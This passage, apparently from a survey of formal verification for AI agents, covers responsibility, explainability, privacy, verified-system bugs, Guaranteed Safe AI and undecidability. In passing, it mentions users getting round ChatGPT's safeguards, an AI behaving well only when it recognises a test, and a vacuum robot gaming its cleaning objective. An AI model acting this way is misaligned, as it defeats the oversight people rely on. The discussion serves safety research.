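| Payment code | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Employee (never consulted) | 0 | 1/6 |

In the optimistic version, either the language model or the payment code could have prevented the payment on its own. In the pessimistic version, passing the case on would have helped only if the employee had also refused. The payment code could still have prevented the violation on its own, so it gets the largest share.

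The shares are useful for deciding where to look for an error first, but less useful for deciding who should be held responsible for it, because they depend on how the modeller divides the system. If the modeller splits the payment code into two consecutive checks, either of which could have rejected the request, the language model's optimistic share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although its behaviour is the same. The software by Baier and colleagues can treat several states as one component, which avoids this problem if the components are chosen sensibly.

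For safety requirements, an algorithm can compute optimistic shares in polynomial time. Computing pessimistic shares is as hard as counting the solutions of a propositional formula. In large models with few responsible states, a method that starts with coarse groups and refines them was faster by several orders of magnitude. In a case study, it helped locate an error in the model of a medical laboratory.

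### Explainability as a requirement

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define an explanation relative to what a person knows. An explanation is something the person is not yet certain of that, if true, would be a cause of the outcome in every situation the person considers possible. "Your scan was blurred" can therefore explain to a customer why the shop refused them, but it can't explain the refusal to an employee who already knew about the blurred scan.

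Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, turn this idea into a requirement on the whole system. They do not evaluate individual explanations. They ask whether the system always gives people enough information to work out why something happened. For job applicants, the requirement is

G(¬offer → ⋁ K_applicant((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

The large ∨ ranges over pairs of attributes α and β that the applicant could have had. The counterfactual (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer is true if an offer is made in at least one of the runs most similar to the actual one in which the applicant has α and β. The whole formula means that whenever applicants get no offer, they know a particular change that would have brought one.

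In the example, an applicant chooses one of three fields (accounting, sales or IT) and applies as a man or a woman. At the same time, a recruiter chooses a preferred field and gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. In one version of the system, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference afterwards, and in the other, the applicant sees only their own application and the result.

Suppose that a woman applies for IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. She gets no offer, but would have got one by applying for sales. If she sees the recruiter's preference, she knows this, and the requirement is met. If she doesn't, her observations also fit a run in which the recruiter wanted a woman for accounting and applying for sales would have failed. Every other application she could have made would also have failed in some run that fits her observations, so she knows of no particular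 change that would have worked, and the requirement is not met.

She does know, even in the second version, that some other application would have succeeded. A weaker requirement asks for no more than this:

G(¬offer → K_applicant((⋁ (α ∧ β)) ◇→ offer))

The two formulas differ in the position of K. In the first, there is a particular change that the applicant knows would have worked, while in the second, the applicant knows that some change would have worked but may not know which.

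The two versions of the system have the same runs, and applicants can force the same outcomes in both. No LTL formula can therefore distinguish them, and neither can a monitor that checks one run against an LTL formula. Whether an applicant knows something depends on the other runs that would have looked the same to them. A requirement on a set of runs, rather than on each run separately, is called a hyperproperty.

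Checking such a requirement is decidable for models with finitely many states. Finkbeiner and Siber translate each formula into a version of first-order logic whose variables stand for a moment on a particular run. The predicate E(x, y) means that x and y are the same moment on possibly different runs. "The applicant knows φ" becomes "φ is true at this moment on every run that has given the applicant the same observations so far", and the counterfactual becomes a similar statement about the most similar runs. A model-checking algorithm already existed for this logic. In the worst case, the method's running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of knowledge and counterfactual operators, but the hiring formulas have very little nesting.

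A system can meet the requirement and still be unfair. A recruiter who rejects women meets it as long as the women find out that a man would have got the job. Finkbeiner and Siber let the modeller exclude alternatives in which the applicant has a different gender, so that explanations cover only what the applicant could have changed. The system then fails the requirement whenever gender was the reason for a rejection. Finkbeiner and Siber also define a version that allows causes outside the applicant's control, such as the recruiter's preference.

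The refund shop could use the same method. If the agent replies only "request closed", a customer can't tell whether the scan or the order number was at fault, so the agent doesn't meet the requirement. Naming the faulty item in the reply would fix this, and the shop could verify the fix before any customer uses the agent. However, the method can explain a rejection only if the model includes the reason for it. If a neural network rejects a passport scan and the model includes only the labels "passed" and "failed", the model cannot show what the customer should have changed about the photograph.

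### The conflict with privacy

Information that explains an outcome to one person can reveal something about another. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, examine this conflict in a Dutch auction, where the price falls at every step and the first bidder wins. Their requirement for a losing bidder has the form

G(loss → ∃X K_bidder(X caused the loss))

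Here X is a set of sequences of the bidder's own actions, such as "no bid at the first or second step". Logics that quantify over sets of runs are undecidable in general. This one is decidable for a restricted class of formulas, which includes all the requirements in the study, because each outcome has exactly one cause in the sense defined. The algorithm therefore only has to check that the cause is the same on every run the bidder cannot distinguish from the actual one, rather than search for X.

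Suppose bidder 2 bids at the second step and bidder 1 at the third. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first step, or by bidding at the second and winning the tie. In a blind auction, bidder 1 does not know this because, as far as it knows, bidder 2 may have bid at the first step, in which case a bid at the second would have been too late. Publishing all the bids gives bidder 1 this information but also reveals what everyone else did. A third design broadcasts only a signal when the first bid arrives, so bidder 1 knows when it was too late to bid, but not who bid.

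| Auction | Losers know what they should have done | Losers know how the others caused the loss | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | Yes |
| All bids public | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signal at the first bid | Yes | No | Only with three or more bidders |

With two bidders, the signal reveals who bid, because a bidder who hears it without having bid knows it was the other one. The prototype tool found this exception automatically. It checked each requirement for up to five bidders in less than eleven seconds. In a coin-matching game, its running time grew polynomially with the size of the model. The tool can handle models with up to several thousand states, which is enough for the rules of an auction or a refund desk but far too few for a neural network.

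Rock paper scissors shows how directly the two aims can conflict. A player who loses and sees only the result can work out what the opponent played, and therefore which move would have won. Some people add a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then cannot tell whether the opponent played paper or the well. This makes the opponent's move harder to infer, but the loser also no longer knows which move would have won, because scissors beats paper and paper beats the well.

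The refund shop has this problem with the stranger who tests email addresses. The reply "no such account" is a good explanation for an honest customer who made a typing error, but the stranger also learns from it that the address has no account. The reply "the address and order number do not match" protects the accounts if the agent gives it whether or not the account exists. An honest customer then knows that some other combination would have worked but not which part to correct, so the reply meets only the weaker of the two requirements in the hiring example.

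### Other sources of reasons

Explanations can also draw on the records that a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps of its beliefs, goals and plans. The architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose for robots in hazardous places sends all sensor data and decisions through one central part, which contains the BDI agent and a separate program called the Explainer. In their example, a rover heading for waypoint B in a nuclear waste store turns off to waypoint C. When an operator asks why, the Explainer looks up the rule against collisions and the belief that triggered the change, which was that there was an obstacle on the way to B.

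The Explainer could also answer questions about actions the robot has not attempted. If an inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the Explainer has the agent try to select a plan for going there, without moving the rover, and reports the condition that blocks the plan, such as X being too close to a storage drum.

This kind of explanation uses the same records that selected the action, an advantage over a language model's account of itself, which may leave out what influenced the answer. But the explanation cannot trace an action further back than the agent's beliefs. If a neural network mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the Explainer would report an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator the camera image as well. Their paper presents a design and worked examples, not a working system.

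When a network chooses the actions, researchers have no beliefs to read, but they can record its behaviour and search for a short formula that describes it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists methods that learn formulas from examples of good behaviour, and sometimes of bad behaviour. Many of them use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to LTL. For example, F[0,30](distance < 2) means that the distance is below 2 at some moment within the next 30 units of time. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network whose computation corresponds to an STL formula, so ordinary training methods can find a formula that fits the data.

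A learned formula is a hypothesis about the policy. A program might learn from the refund agent's logs that every refund follows a verification, but also that no refund exceeds £150, because nobody has asked for more. A model checker can check whether each formula holds in every run of the model, and a formula that does is a guarantee of the model's behaviour as well as a summary of it.

For a single decision by a classifier, logic offers a precise meaning of "reason". Let x be the input, with features such as the age of an account, and let N be the classifier. A sufficient reason is a smallest set S of features such that

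for every input x′ that agrees with x on S, N(x′) = N(x)

Suppose a fraud filter refuses a refund if at least two of three warnings apply: the account is new, the address does not match, and the amount is large. For a customer with all three warnings, any two form a sufficient reason. The shop might tell this customer that the filter refused the refund because the account is new and the address does not match. This is correct, but if the customer corrects the address, the filter will refuse again because the account is new and the amount is large. A customer who wants to know what to do needs the smallest change that reverses the decision, which here means removing two warnings.

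Checking that a set of features is sufficient is a verification problem of the same form as local robustness, with those features fixed and the others free. It is therefore practical for decision trees and small networks but can take exponential time for larger networks. The result also may not be readable, since a sufficient reason for rejecting a passport photograph could be a list of thousands of pixels.

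### Can people understand specifications?

All these methods assume that somebody can understand the result. Papers on formal methods often describe temporal-logic formulas as interpretable, but Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found that researchers rarely test this. In 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made the claim, no one but the authors was asked to interpret the formulas.

Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Participants saw the starting position of a grid-based capture-the-flag game and an STL specification of the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

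Participants saw the specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so the symbols do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Those familiar with formal methods tended to do better, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

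A follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, higher than in the first study, but active learning does not explain the increase, because people who learned actively, with or without feedback, did not do significantly better than those who did not.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an easier task in *Little Tricky Logic*, in which people who already knew LTL judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. These participants scored higher than those in the capture-the-flag study, though they also had only two options to choose from.

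A defender of formal methods can reply that a model checker should do the participants' task of deciding whether every plan that meets a specification wins the game. The person only has to understand the statement the tool has proved, such as "blue always wins". The refund rule, G(refunded → verified), has four symbols, excluding brackets, whereas the specifications in the first study had 17 to 49.

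This is a good reason to publish the final requirement instead of a long list of constraints that imply it, but somebody still has to judge whether the requirement is the right one. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) covers robots that follow instructions translated from ordinary language into LTL. It notes that a proof of correctness only shows that the robot's behaviour satisfies the translated formula, so people must check that the formula matches what the user wanted. To do this, they have to think of behaviour that the formula allows and nobody wants, which is the task the participants did worst at.

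Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside a specification, asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one, and training them more like auditors, who look for ways to break rules. They had not tested these ideas. The refund rule allows a verified customer to be paid twice for the same order, so the shop could show an employee a run in which this happens and ask whether it is acceptable.

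## Judging what a guarantee covers

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a refund agent and describes it as "formally verified". The shop can't conclude from this that anyone has proved anything about the agent. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from an AI safety conference, defines verification as "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. A good test report could meet that definition, so the shop should first ask the supplier for the theorem.

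Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the agent's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. They point out that a verified agent can still do harm in two ways. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the agent may meet the requirements and behave badly anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Two other things can go wrong outside the theorem, because the proof tool may have a bug and the supplier may install a different program. So a proof that M ⊨ φ supports a safe deployment only with four premises:

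1. The model M covers everything the real system can do that matters to φ.
2. The specification φ says what people want.
3. The tool that checked the proof is sound.
4. The deployed system is the one that the engineers verified.

If the shop is 95% sure of each premise, and its doubts are independent, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true. If a premise is false, the agent may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

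The kind of failure narrows down the cause. If the deployed agent violates φ, premise 1, 3 or 4 is false. If it does harm without violating φ, the specification was wrong or incomplete.

### Where the faults lay in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found in a study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps data consistent across several servers. The team read the code and the specifications, and tested the programs with faulty network traffic and file-system errors.

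| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got only part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make IronFleet's tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once |

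In most of the shim-layer bugs, the first premise was false. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite a new value with an old one. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which led to clients getting wrong answers to later requests.

The faulty components were typically only a few hundred lines long. In more than eight months, the team found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, although such bugs are common in mature unverified systems. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the search focused on source code and specifications, so it may have missed faults elsewhere. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

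Tests of compilers found a similar pattern. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This initially included the verified compiler CompCert, but its mistranslations came from parts that its developers had not verified. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes the team's finding that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they found in every other compiler. Csmith had found no mistranslations in the early 2011 version of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

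Verified software has also withstood deliberate attack, according to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026). In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, security specialists tried to break into real vehicles, including a helicopter, but failed to compromise verified components such as the seL4 kernel.

A proof about a design guarantees much less about the programs that implement it. Raft, the consensus algorithm Etcd uses, has a formal specification, yet Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs that implement it. Antithesis, which sells testing software, still expects that programmers would have made far more errors if they had started without the specification.

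### Evidence for each premise

The shop should ask which behaviours the model leaves out and how the supplier compared it with the running system. The most useful tests are at the boundary of the verified part. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only unverified components, mainly at this boundary, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. In the refund agent, the boundary is the code that turns the language model's text into a refund request and the code that reads the identity service's reply. A tester can send each message twice, cut it off halfway or delay it by an hour. Tolmach and Klaus suggest another check that takes little effort, compiling the model into a program, running it and the original on the same generated inputs, and comparing the results. The clearest sign that the model has failed is a log entry it does not allow.

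Readers can easily miss that a proof ignores rounding or hardware problems. Proofs about neural networks often treat the networks' numbers as exact, but computers round them. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that this simplification makes the conclusions irrelevant. Most proofs also assume that the hardware works, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

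**The specification.** Nobody can prove that a formula matches what people want, so the shop has to ask for indirect evidence, such as example runs, vacuity test results and the name of a reviewer who did not write the formula. If the formula is wrong, customers complain or money goes missing while every monitor reports that the agent complies.

To check the verification tool, the shop should get the proof itself, not just a certificate, and run it through a second, independently written checker. The shop can also run two tests, one where it gives the tool a statement it knows is false and one where it stops the tool mid-run. The tool should report a failure in both. It is a warning sign if the two checkers disagree or if someone finds a counterexample to something the tool has "proved".

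**The deployed system.** If the shop runs the agent itself, it can build the program from the verified source code and compare its cryptographic fingerprint with the installed copy's. A mismatch, or an update without a new proof, means the guarantee may no longer apply. The comparison has to include the processor and the libraries. For instance, the 2026 no-crash proofs for open-source libraries are for a RISC-V computer, not the machines most people use.

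Dickson (2024) concludes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a customer who reaches the agent over the internet has no way to know whether a proof matches the system at the other end. Cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but both need trustworthy hardware, and Ammann's 2026 thesis lists the problem as needing further work.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

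A small guard with a clear rule can meet all four premises fairly well. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees for much more capable systems, including ones that could cause catastrophes. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

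Their proposal has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The team grades each component on a scale:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
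| Specification | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proved bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The refund guard is close to the top of the first and third scales because its short proof holds for any customer and any language model, although it still relies on the identity service. Its specification is only at level 3. Guaranteed Safe AI aims to raise the level of the specification without weakening the proof. A broader specification usually requires a more detailed world model.

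Like the refund agent's monitor, the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, so it doesn't have to analyse the network. This answers one of Hatfield-Dodds' two main objections, that networks with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. His other is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the world model is accurate. He would rather researchers identify specific threats and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

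### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's essay illustrates this objection with the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers used formal verification on the rover's landing software, but their guarantee covered only errors in the program, not a defective transistor or the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect program would leave the other 80%.

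The biological example is more extreme. Dickson argues that a verifier would have to simulate the effects of new viruses on a human body over years to prove that a DNA-synthesis machine can never make anything harmful. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The verifier would also need detailed measurements of a body as a starting point, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of a brain. For a chatbot that must never spread misinformation, it isn't even clear whose minds the model should include.

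*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, argues that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and possibly more. To rule out infection by a virus, a verifier could model a tiny patch of a human cell's surface and check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter the cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people, and nobody has to simulate a whole body. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that building a full defence on it is beyond current capabilities. It covers only human infection, so a virus that destroys crops could pass.

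Dalrymple and colleagues mention an even narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. One reader of Dickson's essay complained that it attacks the broadest version of the proposal and ignores versions like this one. The complaint is fair, but the narrow version does not protect anyone from other pathogens.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, so that the proof has to hold for every response in a given set. This works for the refund rule, which does not depend on how customers react. It works badly for a requirement such as "the agent never misleads a customer", because somebody could misunderstand almost any sentence. The requirement cannot be proved if the model allows every reaction, and excluding some reactions requires evidence that they never occur. One commenter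 on Ammann's reply asks how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology, and another calls the hope of useful sound approximations "risible".

The defenders' second reply is that a guarantee can be a bound on a probability. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever happened before. Then the agent satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

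(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an ε of no more than about 0.00001. That value also needs justification. By the rule of three, justifying it through observation takes about 300,000 steps without a discrepancy, and the result applies only to similar conditions. The limits of testing therefore apply to the model too. However, developers can reuse a well-tested world model for many agents.

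Short time horizons reduce n. In one design that Ammann describes, a simple backup controller stands by while an advanced AI system runs a process. Before each step, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the process to safety a couple of steps later. If it couldn't, the backup takes over immediately. This design suits a machine that can slow down or stop, but it doesn't help when one action does irreversible harm, such as sending private data to a stranger.

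Ammann also recommends monitors that compare the world with the model and switch to a safe mode when the two differ. The commenter who used the word "risible" approves of monitoring but finds it pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the model matches the world, and a monitor checks whether it does, so it makes sense to have both.

Dalrymple and colleagues go further, arguing that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow, because the system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can audit. They also reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts those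 assumptions where others can criticise them.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagree less about what is feasible than about how much it matters. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do. She proposes it for electricity grids, supply chains and secure software, where the science is well understood. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this can replace work on the safety of general systems. People will still want general systems for tasks that explicit software does badly, and a single loop of code can turn a tool that only recommends actions into an agent that takes them.

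Dickson also predicted that AI would not help much with modelling and specification until it was too late. For software, this now looks too pessimistic, since AI systems wrote many usable models and most of the large proofs of 2026. There is much less evidence about biology or human behaviour.

### From a gatekeeper to verified software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Demonstrating the gatekeeper was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through such systems.

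In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled its plan to fund a specialised machine-learning team because general AI systems were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In the revised thesis of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, moved the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof, and said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure.

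This is a retreat from the original political aim, but the programme still hopes to extend formal methods to energy, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027. The thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check some scientific models, such as those of the climate or the economy, for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still make wrong predictions, so a proof of consistency would not satisfy the first premise.

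The thesis also predicts that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, the need for trust will shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people have to review. ARIA is therefore funding tools that draw reviewers' attention to hidden assumptions and surprising cases. It also treats who decides what risk is acceptable as a separate research problem.

*The Singapore Consensus* is similarly cautious about what current methods can assure. It states that the science of building trustworthy AI does not yet cover all risks, that precise quantitative risk assessment is an open problem, and that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. Even ordinary evaluations are fragile, since small changes in an experiment's design can produce very different conclusions about an AI system's values. Contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so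 some people inside AI companies share this caution.

### The objection from undecidability

Some critics argue that guarantees for advanced AI are impossible in principle. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses results including those on incompleteness and incomputability to conclude that nobody can have complete control of such a system. Haider uses "complete control" to mean that people can predict everything the system does and that it always meets its safety requirements.

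The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it.

To see why, suppose a checker could decide whether any given agent ever breaks the refund rule by paying an unverified customer. For any program P, we could write an agent that runs P and then, if P halts, pays an unverified customer. This agent breaks the rule exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

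The theorem also implies that, for any sound system of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe within that system. If every safe program had such a proof, an algorithm could run a program on more and more inputs to look for a violation, while listing all proofs to look for one that the program is safe. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so the algorithm would decide whether any program is safe, which the theorem rules out.

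But engineers can still use a checker that is inconclusive for some programs, as long as they refuse to deploy anything it can't approve. They can also require the developer to supply a proof, since checking a given proof is decidable. Both policies have the drawback of rejecting some safe programs, but this isn't dangerous.

Better still, they can design the system so that the hard question doesn't matter. If the agent that runs P can pay customers only through the guard code, it never pays an unverified customer, whether or not P halts. Nobody can decide in general whether such an agent will request a forbidden refund, but proving that the guard will reject the request is easy. This is compatible with Haider's conclusion, because proving one property does not require predicting everything else the agent does.

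Rice's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. It doesn't apply to a computer with a fixed amount of memory, because an algorithm could in principle examine all of the computer's states. For large networks, the practical obstacle is that there are too many cases to check.

Agents that rewrite themselves face a related limit. Russell and colleagues point out that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot simply establish the reliability of another system like itself. An agent therefore cannot easily justify trusting its successor's proofs on the grounds that they come from a similar reasoner. If a fixed outside checker that the agent cannot modify examines each new version, the agent doesn't need this kind of trust, though people still have to trust the checker.

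### Questions to put to a claimed guarantee

Dykstra lists conditions for relying on a system that nobody fully understands. They include explicit assumptions and evidence that others can inspect, but also a responsible person, a record of what remains unknown, and upkeep as the system changes. A buyer can turn these conditions and the four premises into questions:

1. What exactly is the theorem, including every assumption?
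2. Which parts of the agent and its surroundings does the model leave out, and what happens if they misbehave?
3. What is the worst behaviour that the specification still allows?
4. If the guarantee is a probability, what data support the numbers in the model?
5. Can we check the proof ourselves, with a tool from someone else?
6. How can we tell that the system we are using is the one in the proof?
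7. Which changes cancel the guarantee, and who has to tell us?
8. Who or what will notice when an assumption fails, and what will the agent do then?
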